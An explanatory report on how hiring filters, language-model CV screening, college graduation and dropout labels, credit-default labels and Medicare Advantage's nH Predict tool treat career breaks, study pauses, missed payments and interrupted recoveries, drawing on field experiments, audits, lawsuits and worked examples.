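The years format shows only active time, whereas dates also show elapsed time. The years format may be harder to use with software, however. The researchers left out vacancies that required employment dates, which were only 1% of those in their pilot. They did not test how automatic filters treat CVs without dates, and some employers might set their filters to reject one as incomplete.

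### Earlier experiments that found a penalty

Nicks and colleagues also summarise earlier field experiments, most of which found that employers responded badly to long periods out of work.

| Country and applicants | Current time out of work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Nine months | About 20% fewer callbacks |
| Belgium, male graduates | One year since university | Applicants straight from university got 23% more positive responses |
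| United States | Eight months, compared with one month | About 45% fewer callbacks |
| Switzerland, women | Two and a half years | 51 points less likely to get an interview |
| United States, parents | 18 months | Half as many callbacks when the gap was for childcare as when it was for unemployment |

The penalty did not grow steadily with time out of work. In the first US experiment, it changed little after eight months. In Switzerland, women who had been out of work for less than six months were more likely to get an interview than women with a job.

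Nicks and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differed. Employers may expect a woman to have a gap and so penalise it less. Sarah Smith was also about to move from Nottingham, and employers might have thought she was less likely to move, or would start later, if she still had a job there. That could have lowered the callback rate for the CV without a gap. The earlier experiments also covered different jobs and countries. The UK result is therefore a reason to doubt that the penalty is the same everywhere, but it does not disprove the earlier findings.

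The two experiments that looked at care also had different results. US employers in the last row of the table strongly preferred applicants with a gap due to unemployment over those with a gap due to childcare, while UK employers responded equally to applicants with unexplained gaps and those with childcare gaps. A model trained on American hiring decisions might therefore penalise carers in particular, whereas one trained on decisions like those in the UK trial would be unlikely to distinguish childcare gaps from unexplained ones.

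Swedish employers penalised applicants who had been out of work for nine months when they applied, but not those whose gap was in the past. The six-month filter that Fuller and colleagues describe can reject someone for a gap that ended years ago, and so treat her more harshly than a human recruiter would.

### Early tests of language models

A language model used for screening may never have been trained on the employer's own decisions. It generates a score or an answer from the words in the CV, and developers cannot easily predict how a gap will affect that output. Researchers therefore change the CV and check whether the output changes.

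In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) tested how three models treat parental leave, using 334 real CVs from information technology, teaching and construction. They edited some copies to say that the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave, caring for two children. They then asked the models whether each CV was appropriate for a given job category.

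Maternity leave significantly changed the share of suitable CVs that an early version of Anthropic's Claude accepted. Google's Bard showed no such effect. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference in that share either, but leave affected how often it correctly rejected CVs from the wrong category.

The university's own press release, NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), reports that Bard showed a consistent lack of bias. Some press coverage wrongly claimed that all the models rejected CVs with maternity gaps.

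The task was also easier than hiring, since the models had to categorise CVs, not decide whom an employer should interview. A teacher's CV still belongs in the teaching category after two years of leave, so Claude was wrong to change its answer. But Claude was also the least accurate of the three models overall, at 68% compared with about 94% for the other two.

The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the gap from the effect of how the CV described it, because the added sentence mentioned two children and nursery school as well as time away from work. NYU Tandon reports that when the researchers examined Alpaca, a smaller model whose workings they could inspect, some of its outputs contained objections to including personal information about maternity leave. Maternity leave no longer had a significant effect when Claude classified its own summaries of the CVs, although between 28%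 and 55% of its summaries for women still mentioned the gap. This suggests that the wording or layout mattered as well as the leave itself.

These models are now several generations old. The results are evidence that models available at the same time can treat a gap differently, but they aren't a guide to how current models behave.

### What newer models say about gaps

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, whether a candidate with an employment gap performs as well on the job as one without. They also tested the opposite statement, varied the accompanying instructions and repeated the test in 12 languages. They scored the resulting 720 answers per model on a scale from −2 (strongly against candidates with gaps) to +2 (strongly in favour of treating them as equals).

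All ten models had positive averages, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2. Three of the models rejected the claim that people with gaps perform worse, but their average response to the claim that these people perform equally well was neutral or slightly negative.

A model that agrees with a general statement about gaps can still give a lower score to a CV that contains one. Human recruiters show a similar inconsistency. Nicks and colleagues note that HR professionals say in interviews that they prefer applicants to explain a gap, yet explaining it made no difference to callbacks in the trial. Guey and colleagues know of no study that directly establishes whether people with gaps perform equally well once hired, so the models' agreement is not evidence that they do.

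### An "experience gap" is not a career break

*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how each part of an applicant's profile affected a model's scores. The researchers created 10,800 profiles of freelance software developers and had Gemini 2.0 Flash score each profile out of ten against each of 16 project descriptions. The largest penalty, 2.25 points, was for an "experience gap".

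The term means that the freelancer had less experience than the client asked for, not that they had taken time out. The profiles had one, five or nine years of experience, and every project required at least five. The study did not include career breaks.

The result still matters to people with a gap in their work history. Suppose two developers started work six years ago, and one has since taken two years off to care for a child. She has four years of experience and falls short of the five-year requirement, while her colleague meets it. The study did not test four years of experience, so it cannot show how large her penalty would be. The requirement may be reasonable if the employer really needs five years of practice. It would also apply equally to someone who started work four years ago.

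Freelancers with no completed projects on the platform also received a large penalty, of 1.2 points. A parent who turns to freelancing after a break would have no completed projects there, however much experience she had from ordinary jobs. By contrast, a preference for part-time work lowered scores by only 0.09 points, which was not statistically significant. The model's explanations treated hours as negotiable.

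### What the 2026 CV audits leave out

Several larger tests of CV screening published in 2026 concentrated on characteristics other than gaps. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared names associated with different races and sexes across 14 models, using 24,024 paired applications per model for race alone. Roy and colleagues varied names and qualifications in 210 CVs. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) tested three models and found very small effects of race and gender. It also found a preference for applicants who appeared more experienced, but traced most of this to how the researchers had built the CVs.

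No CV audit published in 2026 appears to vary career gaps directly, so it is unknown whether current language models penalise a gap when they screen applicants. Some audits find only small effects of race and gender, but a model could treat men and women equally when their CVs are otherwise identical and still mark down anyone with a gap. Such a penalty would harm women more, because more women than men take time out to give care.

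The four CVs from the UK trial would be a good starting point for a test, but a language model may also react to the change in format. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote the CVs of 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications. For example, they turned bullet points into paragraphs or added the kind of errors that occur when software extracts text from a document. They then compared candidates in pairs to see which one each of six small open models scored higher. Depending on the model, the rewriting changed the result of between 28% and 46% of these comparisons.

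Because the scores are that unstable, a different score for one CV with a gap is very weak evidence that the gap caused the difference. Researchers would need to compare the effect of a gap with the effect of harmless rewording across many pairs of CVs.

Researchers would also have to decide whether to keep experience or starting date constant. In the UK trial, Sarah Smith had nine years of experience in every version of her CV, so her career started two and a half years earlier on the CVs with a gap. That could make her seem older. If researchers instead gave every applicant the same starting date, the one with the gap would have less experience, and the test could confuse a penalty for the break with a penalty for inexperience like the one Hoffmann and colleagues found. Testing both ways would help to separate the two penalties.

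## What happens when students and borrowers are judged against a deadline?

Colleges and lenders keep years of records but often reduce them to a yes or no at a fixed deadline. A college may record whether a student graduated within six years, and a lender may record whether a borrower fell 90 days behind on payments within two years. Neither answer includes the reason for a delay. A student who had a baby and a borrower who was in hospital can both count as failures, even if the student later graduates and the borrower repays everything.

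### How the US graduation rate treats a pause

The Student Right-to-Know Act requires US colleges to report a graduation rate, which is collected by a federal agency, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES). The form, *Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS) 2024-25 through 2026-27* (NCES, 2025), covers students who were new to college and began full-time. Colleges report how many of them completed their programme within 150% of the normal time, which is six years for a four-year degree.

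Students stay in this group even if they switch to part-time study, transfer or drop out. Colleges may remove only those who died, became totally and permanently disabled, or left to serve in the armed forces, a federal foreign aid service or an official church mission. A college can therefore exclude a student who leaves for two years as a missionary, but it must count one who leaves for two years to nurse her mother or recover from cancer, and its rate falls if she misses the deadline.

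Suppose Priya starts a four-year degree full-time, takes a year off when her son is born, and graduates five years after she started. She meets the six-year deadline with a year to spare. If her son also falls ill before she finishes and she takes another 18 months off, she graduates after six and a half years and misses the deadline, although she has still studied for only four years. The 150% rule gives students some extra time, but slow study can use it up as well as interruptions.

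This rate excludes students who start part-time. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Research Reports* puts the number of part-time undergraduates at 5.7 million in autumn 2025. First-time, full-time students are typically a small fraction of community college students, according to NCES's *Understanding and Improving the Usage of the OM Survey Component*. A student who starts full-time and then cuts back is counted, but she has little time to spare. If she completes a quarter of a four-year degree in her first year and then studies at half speed, she needs seven years.

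NCES has since added measures with later deadlines. NCES's *Measuring Student Success In IPEDS* describes two. One follows the same students to 200% of normal time. The other, Outcome Measures, also includes part-time students and those who transfer in, with checks on their progress four, six and eight years after entry. Someone who takes a four-year degree at half speed needs all eight years, so any pause would put her past the last check.

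The graduation-rate form breaks results down by sex, race or ethnicity, and type of federal aid. It does not collect data on children or care duties, so nobody can use it to calculate a graduation rate for student parents.

### Time enrolled and time away

Better evidence on pauses comes from the National Student Clearinghouse, a non-profit organisation that collects enrolment records from nearly all US colleges. National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Time to Degree* (2026) covers 2.33 million people who earned their first undergraduate qualification in 2024–25. It reports both elapsed time and "active enrolled time", which leaves out breaks. National Student Clearinghouse's *How Student Pathways Affect Time to Degree* defines a break, or stopout, as more than 123 days without enrolment, and gives these medians for bachelor's degrees:

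| Number of breaks | Elapsed time | Time enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 years | 3.7 years |
| One | 5.1 years | 4.0 years |
| Two | 7.3 years | 4.3 years |
| Three | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| More than three | 16.3 years | 6.0 years |

Graduates with two breaks typically took 3.6 years longer to graduate than those with none, but spent only about seven more months enrolled. The typical graduate with one break would miss a four-year deadline but meet a six-year one, while the typical graduate with two breaks would miss both.

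Time enrolled is close to active time as defined earlier, except that it counts a part-time year as a full year. A parent who studies at half speed for eight years without a break therefore has eight years of enrolled time, and subtracting breaks doesn't reduce it.

Demographic groups differed little among graduates who had never taken a break, but gaps by gender, race and ethnicity, and neighbourhood income appeared among those who had. *Most, but Not All, College Graduates Finish Degrees On Time* (Sanchez, 2026) lists Black, Hispanic and Native American students among those who often took longer, along with adult and part-time students. If the gaps come mostly from breaks, a model trained on elapsed time would learn group differences that have little to do with how long people need to study.

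The records do not give the reason for a break. *Student Pathways Affect Time to Degree* (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2016), an earlier summary, reports that late starts, part-time study and breaks "often" result from family and work obligations, but it does not separate family from work. Both sets of figures also cover only graduates, so they cannot show how many students take a break and never finish.

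### How many students come back

Many students who leave college don't finish, at least not quickly. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Some College, No Credential Student Outcomes* (2026) counted 37.77 million working-age Americans who had left college without a qualification. In 2024–25, 1.03 million of them (2.7%) returned. Of those who had returned a year earlier, 14.7% earned their first qualification within two years. Among those who earned nothing in their first year back, 60.1% were still enrolled the next year.

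These figures describe long absences. Someone who joined the count in 2024–25 had last enrolled in 2022, so a student who takes one term off to recover from an operation would not be counted. The 2.7% is a rate for a single year, so the share who ever return must be higher. People who had already done at least two years' worth of full-time study in the previous decade returned at a rate of 7.5%.

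Extending the deadline changes the recorded outcome for fewer students than the figures for graduates might suggest. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Yearly Progress and Completion* (2025), 64.8% of students who started in autumn 2017 finished within eight years. The six-year rate has stayed between 61.1% and 61.4% since the 2016 cohort, so only about one in 11 of those who missed the six-year deadline finished in the next two years.

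The deadline matters more for part-time students. Six years after starting, 34.1% of them had finished and 51.7% had left, leaving about 14% still studying, compared with about 8% of full-time starters. Labelling everyone still studying as a failure is wrong for some of them, and for a larger share of part-time starters than full-time ones.

A college may also have no record that a former student resumed studying elsewhere. Only 34.4% of people who came back in 2024–25 returned to the college they had last attended. If Priya re-enrols near her parents and graduates there, her first college can report her as a transfer at best. In a model's training data from that college, she would be an example of someone who did not finish.

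### What counts as dropping out

Colleges also train models to predict dropout, and researchers define it in several ways. *Modelling higher education dropouts using sparse and interpretable post-clustering logistic regression* (2025) notes that definitions often include students who do not enrol for consecutive academic periods. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) counts only students with an official status of "Withdrawn" and a valid date of leaving, and treats everyone else as censored. The choice makes a large difference to Priya:

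| Label | One pause, graduates after 5 years | Two pauses, graduates after 6.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated within four years | No | No |
| Graduated within six years | Yes | No |
| Graduated within eight years | Yes | Yes |
| Missed two terms in a row | Dropout | Dropout |
| Officially withdrew | Depends on her paperwork | Depends on her paperwork |

Under the rule about missed terms, she is labelled a dropout during her first pause, even though she later earns a degree. Under the official-status rule, she is a dropout if the college told her to withdraw and reapply, but a censored case if it gave her a leave of absence. Two colleges with identical students could train different models because one has a better leave policy.

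The most direct test would be to train the same model on two definitions and compare whom it flags, but none of these studies was designed to do that. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) examines how prediction varies between groups, including women, students from low-income families and students who are the first in their family to attend college. Its groups do not include parents or students with health problems.

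The closest evidence comes from a public college in Ontario. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 records of new students to replicate the kind of early-warning model the college had bought, which flags at-risk students so that advisers can contact them. The college labelled students successful if they finished within the programme's "allowable period", and grouped withdrawal, academic failure and transfer together as unsuccessful. McConvey and colleagues call this label "an institutional artifact, not a neutral fact about students", and point out that every fairness measure they report depends on it.

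The model flagged students under 25 most often. If the label mainly penalised carers, one might expect it to flag older students more, since many of them combine study with care or a job. The allowable period may be long enough to absorb most pauses, or older students at this college may do well. Age is also a poor guide to who has care duties, which the college did not record. In the US, by contrast, older students finish less often, with a six-year completion rate of 36.6% for those who start at 25 or older and 63.8% for those who start at 20 or younger.

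McConvey and colleagues then tried six ways of adjusting the model's output to make it fairer. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and two of them favoured groups that were already advantaged. All six treated the college's label as the truth, so none could have corrected cases where the label recorded a pause as failure. The way the labels work suggests that early-warning models mislabel carers and ill students, but nobody has yet measured how often.

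### The borrower who catches up

Lenders typically train credit scores on the same kind of label. A borrower is "bad" if she falls at least 90 days behind within a set period, often 12 or 24 months, and "good" if she is never seriously late. Developers often call the people in between, such as those who were 60 days late at worst, "indeterminate" and leave them out of the training data.

Suppose Rosa takes out a loan with 36 monthly payments. In month 10 she becomes ill and goes on unpaid leave, then misses four payments. By month 13 the earliest of them is 90 days overdue. She goes back to work, catches up by month 20 and makes her last payment on schedule in month 36. With a 24-month window she counts as a bad borrower because she fell 90 days behind within it, although she repaid the whole loan by the planned date.

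A shorter or later illness could have changed her label. If she had missed two payments and caught up in month 12, she would have been at most 60 days late, and the developer might have dropped her from the data. If she had fallen ill in month 24, she would have been less than 30 days late when the window closed and been labelled good. A pause that starts near the end of the window may not count at all, whereas on the bookkeeping course described earlier, the timing of a pause made little difference.

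Leaving out indeterminate borrowers removes many of the shortest interruptions from the training data, so the model learns little about how people recover from them. It still has to score new applicants who have missed one or two payments, using what it learned from clearer cases.

The lender has a better reason to object to Rosa's pause than a college has to object to Priya's. It went without her payments for months, probably paid staff to chase them, and could not know when she was 90 days behind that she would recover. A score based on this label predicts reasonably well who will fall behind, but it predicts less reliably who will cause a loss.

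Some lenders have the records to distinguish borrowers who repay late from those who never repay. *Recovery Risk* (2014) studied about 22,000 loans that defaulted between 2009 and 2011, with default defined by the lender as 90 days overdue. The data included how long borrowers then took to repay in full and which loans the lender lost completely. A developer with such data could train a model on eventual loss, but would have to wait longer for the label.

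### Modelling when borrowers default

Survival models use the month of default as the outcome instead of a yes or no, and treat loans that are still open as censored. Lenders use them partly because accounting rules require an estimate of losses over a loan's lifetime, the subject of *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025).

Early repayment is a competing event, since a loan that a borrower has paid off can no longer default. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) models the two together for car loans, with adjustments for loans that enter the data late or are still open when it ends. Let $h_d(s)$ and $h_p(s)$ be the chances that a loan still open at the start of month $s$ defaults or ends in early repayment during that month. The share of loans that default by month $t$ is

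$$F_d(t) = \sum_{s=1}^{t} h_d(s) \prod_{u=1}^{s-1}\bigl(1 - h_d(u) - h_p(u)\bigr).$$

The product is the share of loans still open when month $s$ begins. If 0.5% of open loans default each month and borrowers pay off another 2% early, 9.1% of the original loans default within two years. An analyst who treated early repayment as ordinary censoring would estimate 11.3%.

Lenders can lose money when borrowers repay early, because those borrowers stop paying interest. *Random Competing Risks Forests for Large Data* (2022) estimates these losses and observes that persuading such borrowers to repay later could substantially increase margins. Lenders therefore do best when borrowers repay on schedule. A person whose income stops for three months struggles to do this, however willing she is to pay.

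A survival model that allows only one default does not help Rosa, because it ends her record in month 13 and leaves out the 23 months in which she caught up and finished paying. Recurrent-event models, which *Exploring different subtypes of recurrent event Cox-regression models* (2025) applies to lifetime default risk, allow one loan to default more than once. Her later months of payment then count as time in which she could have defaulted again but did not. However, the default that followed her illness in month 10 still counts the same as any other.

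No study here compares default labels for borrowers who were ill or caring for someone with labels for other borrowers, so the harm to people like Rosa is again inferred from the label. Illness can also leave people with less money for years, so some of the extra risk in their scores may be real.

### When lenders had to report a pause as current

If Rosa had phoned her lender in month 10 and arranged to pause her payments for four months, none of those payments would have been overdue. She would have been labelled a good borrower, with the same illness and the same gap in her payments. Her label depends partly on whether the lender offers such a deal and whether she is well enough to ask for it.

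In 2020, the US Congress made this kind of protection a legal requirement through its pandemic relief law, the CARES Act. Lenders that granted an "accommodation", such as a deferral, had to list the loan as current, according to American Banker's *Coronavirus still a threat to credit scores despite congressional relief*. Borrowers with loans held by the Department of Education did not have to ask. VantageScore's *How the CARES Act Protects Your Credit Reports and Credit Scores* says the government suspended their payments and treated them as current.

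The protection mostly worked as intended. A paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that many more households during the pandemic than before it were missing payments while their lenders reported them as current. Their credit scores moved much like those of households that kept paying. The paper concluded that the law had shielded the households that missed payments from penalties.

The law had gaps that particularly affected ill people. NCLC (2022), a consumer law organisation, points out that more than 99% of the medical debts on credit reports came from debt collectors, who never report a debt as current. The law could therefore protect Rosa's loan while her hospital bill still lowered her score. FinRegLab's *Disaster Related Credit Reporting Options* (2020) reported that the terms of relief also varied widely between lenders for debts other than mortgages and student loans.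 American Banker reports that a student-loan company lowered the scores of millions of borrowers by sending incorrect information to the credit bureaus.

Lenders worried that the rule hid risk, and there is some evidence that it did. Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021) reports that about 8% of borrowers who paused their mortgages were already behind at the time, and that lenders then reported the vast majority of them as current. PYMNTS's *NY Fed Research Says Mortgage Forbearance Skews Credit Scores* reports that people who took the relief were much more likely than other mortgage holders to have been behind before the pandemic. An analyst at the New York Fed said scores "may be less informative" as a result.

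The other 92% were up to date on their mortgages when they paused payments. Boctor (2024) found that the relief was highly effective for the households that used it, with no aggregate disruption as they left it in waves. If most of their missed payments had reflected a lasting inability to pay, many of them should have defaulted afterwards.

This suggests that "overdue" would have been a false signal for many of these borrowers. But they also had help that an ordinary borrower on sick leave does not get, including government income support. Having fewer defaults overall also doesn't prove that borrowers who paused were as safe as those with the same score who kept paying. To find out, researchers would have to follow both groups after the relief ended. Recording pauses separately, rather than as late or current, would have preserved the information they need. American Banker reports that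 lenders did attach special disaster codes to many accounts, so some of that information may exist.

The credit industry has used simulations to argue against hiding missed payments. PERC (2021) used 10 million credit records from 2010 and 2017 to simulate removing negative information for everyone. Average scores rose but became less accurate, and lenders would respond by requiring higher scores. PERC's *Addition is Better Than Subtraction* (2022), hosted by the credit-reporting industry's trade association, describes a simulation in which approvals fell by 30% in one model and by 37% for people in the lowest-income households.

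These simulations deleted missed payments whatever their cause, including those of people who had no agreement with their lender. That is much broader than protecting an agreed pause, so the 30% figure is not an estimate of the pandemic law's effect. The mechanism could still operate on a smaller scale. If lenders can no longer use a score to tell a temporary pause from a serious problem, cautious ones may turn down borrowers with either.

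### Applicants on parental leave

Some lenders have refused applicants because they were on leave, before there was any repayment to judge. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has reached several settlements over such refusals, and FHC Michigan (2014) lists seven announcements between April 2012 and July 2014.

Several of the women were still being paid. In a 2016 case, a bank allegedly told a woman on fully paid maternity leave that she had to return to work before it would approve her application. The bank agreed to pay her $40,000, according to Goodwin's *HUD Settles Fair Housing Act Claims Against Bank* (2016). Cornerstone Mortgage, which had at first refused a doctor on paid leave, agreed to the largest settlement described here. The ABA Journal reports that it agreed to pay $765,000, most of it into a fund for other people its policy might have affected.

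Inman's *Lender settles maternity leave discrimination claim* (2012) reports another case, in which a couple said their lender required the wife to go back to work and earn a full two-week paycheck before the purchase could close. The lender denied discriminating but settled for $20,000 (HUD, 2012). Cases like this were still being settled in 2022, when a bank had to adopt a policy that allows approval before an applicant returns from leave (Orrick, 2022).

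In announcing a settlement with Greenlight Financial Services, HUD quoted an official as saying that a lender may not deny or delay a refinancing application just because the applicant is on maternity leave. A lender can still have a legitimate interest in whether an applicant's income will resume. But the lenders in these cases judged that by the date she would return to work, even when they could have looked at her pay and her right to go back to her job.

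The allegations concern loan officers and company policies, and settlements are not proof of wrongdoing. Because the allegations come from people who complained, they cannot be used to estimate how often lenders refuse applicants on leave. None of these cases involves someone on leave to look after a parent or recover from an illness.

A lender that refuses people on leave also can't learn whether they would have repaid, just as an employer that rejects applicants with gaps can't learn how well they would have worked. My Compliance Resource reports that a loan officer told one woman she was a "good risk" but would have to return to work first. She and her husband then got a loan elsewhere, so only the second lender will find out whether they repay.

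## What happens when care is allotted by predicted recovery time?

If a health insurer stops paying on the day a patient is forecast to recover, it may never learn how long she needed care, just as a lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. The best-documented example comes from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of at least three days. Medicare Advantage plans must cover the same care, but they can review each stay and decide when it is no longer necessary.

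Many of these plans hired a company called naviHealth to manage such stays. Its software, nH Predict, uses a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of about six million patients, then projects a length of stay and a discharge date. Ross and Herman (2023) described its use in a series of investigations for the health news site STAT, based on internal documents, court records and interviews with former employees.

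One of the patients was Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. In June 2019, nH Predict projected that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. She spent her life savings while she fought the decision. More than a year later, a judge called it "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of treatment.

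*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes what appears to be the same case. It cites a naviHealth document for the 16.6-day projection and the patient's attorney for the denial on day 17. UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, bought naviHealth only in 2020, so it wasn't responsible for this decision.

### Recoveries that pause

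Dolores Millam's case shows how an interruption can make this kind of forecast wrong. She broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor told her to keep her weight off it for at least six weeks, so she could not practise walking. nH Predict still projected a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying a few days after the projected date, with most of the six weeks still to go. She went home after nearly three months with a bill of almost $40,000, which a judge later said the insurer should pay in full.

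Infections cause similar pauses. Ross and Herman report a case in which nH Predict projected discharge after 13.2 days, although the patient's prescription for intravenous medicine ran for 16 days beyond that. A patient may also catch pneumonia or fall in the nursing home, which a forecast made on arrival cannot predict.

Even a forecast that is correct on average would be too short for many patients. Suppose ten people with the same injury need 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24, 28 and 50 days in a nursing home. If the insurer forecasts the average of 20 days for each of them and stops paying on day 20, three lose cover while they still need care, and the one who needs 50 days loses the most.

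### The 1% goal

According to internal documents Ross and Herman obtained, in 2022 naviHealth gave its case managers a goal of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the projected days. In 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. Former employees said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the goal.

The goal applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If nH Predict allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could use no more than 101. Suppose one of them catches pneumonia and needs eight extra days. To meet the goal, the other nine would together have to use seven fewer days than projected. The case manager therefore has a reason to resist the extra days, or to offset them by shortening the stays of patients who are doing well.

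A company spokesperson said that the goal used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures, and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth also denies that the tool, nH Predict, decides coverage. It says that medical directors make those decisions using Medicare's criteria, and that the tool is a guide to help patients, families and nursing homes plan.

Former employees agreed that a physician made the final decision, and several found the forecasts useful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. But they complained that managers treated the projected date as a target, and that physicians often deferred to it even when case managers recommended more time. If they are right, the company's denial may be literally true even though the forecast had a large effect on when payment stopped. Federal rules that took effect in January 2024 allow insurers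 to use such predictions but not to end care based on a prediction alone.

### How a forecast can remove the evidence against it

If an insurer cuts stays to match a forecast, someone might build the next forecast from records of those shortened stays. Suppose that none of the ten patients above stays after payment stops. The records would then show 20-day stays for the three who needed 24, 28 and 50 days, and the average would fall from 20 to 15.8. An analyst who checked the forecast against these records would conclude that it had been too high.

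Suppose the company retrains its model on these records and applies the new forecast to ten more patients with the same needs, then does so again:

| Round | Forecast and cut-off | Patients who needed longer | Average recorded stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 days | 3 of 10 | 15.8 days |
| 2 | 15.8 days | 6 of 10 | 13.9 days |
| 3 | 13.9 days | 7 of 10 | 12.7 days |

The patients are no healthier in round 3 than in round 1. The decline would be slower in practice, because some people win appeals or pay for extra days themselves, but it would still happen as long as the cut-offs shortened some stays and lengthened none.

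This is how such a system could behave, but there is no public evidence that nH Predict went through these rounds. The company told Ross and Herman that its database includes data on the care of other Medicare Advantage members, but declined to give details of its sources or contents, so it is unclear whether stays that the tool had helped to shorten ever became training data.

The company could prevent much of the problem by recording why each stay ended and treating a stay as censored if it ended because payment stopped. The first round would then correctly show that 30% of patients still needed care on day 20, though not how much longer they needed it.

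The length of past stays was an imperfect measure of need even before any algorithm influenced it. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the 2019 study of health-care costs described earlier, told Ross and Herman that length of stay "is not some biological variable". It also depends on family support, on whether a patient can get around at home, and on what she can afford. In the data, a patient who left after two weeks because her money ran out looks the same as one who recovered in two weeks. A model that learns from her record will underestimate what similar patients need.

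### Why 90% is not the error rate

In November 2023, families of UnitedHealthcare patients sued the company over its use of nH Predict. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the model has a 90% error rate, and that the company relied on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing. News reports often repeat both numbers, but neither measures how often the model is wrong.

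The 90% is the alleged share of appealed denials that the insurer or a judge reversed. The complaint makes this allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something the plaintiffs believe but do not yet claim to be able to prove. If 0.2% of 10,000 denials led to an appeal, there would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, equal to 0.18% of all denials. Nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. An error rate for all decisions would also have to include the stays that the insurer approved.

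The 0.2% comes from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2021*, which covers HealthCare.gov plans, bought mostly by people under 65, rather than Medicare Advantage. For Medicare Advantage, Lipschutz (2026), in *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans*, cites a later KFF analysis of requests for advance approval. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denials in 2024, and insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials.

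Out of 1,000 such denials, that is 115 appeals and about 93 reversals. If the reviewers were always right, at least 9% of the denials were wrong. The share would be 98% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. The range is wide because the outcome is missing for most people, as it was for the students who lost touch with the bookkeeping charity.

The people who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases may be more willing to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. But very ill people may be too weak to appeal, even with a strong case. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg. She received her first termination notice after seven days in a nursing home, although her doctors expected her to need at least eight weeks. She appealed six denials, spending about 20 hours a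 week on the appeals, before she gave up and left. Her wounds got worse, and surgeons later amputated the leg.

A sample of all denials, including uncontested ones, would give a better estimate. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) cites a federal inspector's finding that 13% of the advance-approval requests that Medicare Advantage plans denied met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure covers many insurers and kinds of care, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict either. The nearest evidence on nursing-home stays comes from Acentra, a contractor that hears appeals in 29 states. Lipschutz reports that Acentra found 92% of the Medicare Advantage patients it reviewed still needed skilled care when their plan issued a termination notice. These patients had presumably appealed, so the figure has the same weakness as the 90%.

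The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for nursing home admission in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. The figures don't measure how often payment stopped on a projected date, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make admission decisions.

### Were the extra days necessary?

Insurers have some grounds for wanting shorter stays. Ross and Herman note that nursing homes for decades kept some patients longer than necessary because each day brought in more money, and many patients would rather be at home. Dinerstein describes a study that found nH Predict reduced the use of post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) by 13%, mainly by shortening nursing-home stays. Stays of more than 30 days fell by 56%. The study found no increase in deaths or hospital readmissions, and the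 reductions were larger in for-profit nursing homes, which have more reason to prolong a stay.

Comparisons of Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare are also mostly reassuring about average outcomes. *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries* found that Medicare Advantage patients were 1.5 percentage points less likely to return to hospital, and that those in nursing homes were 2.7 points more likely to have improved within 30 days at everyday tasks such as dressing. But a 2026 study of stroke patients found a 7.1% relative increase in deaths within 30 days among those sent home with home health care, according to Home Health Line, a trade publication. That result concerns where patients went after hospital more than how long they stayed in a nursing home.

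These results make it unlikely that shorter stays did serious harm to the typical patient, but they are much weaker evidence about people whose recovery pauses. Someone like Millam would be in the small group with stays of more than 30 days. Nearly all of the reduction in that group's stays could be harmful without much effect on the overall average. She might also survive and stay out of hospital but still be unable to use the bathroom alone. To find out whether shorter stays harm such patients, researchers would need to compare outcomes separately for those with infections, weight-bearing restrictions or other setbacks.

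### Where the lawsuit stands

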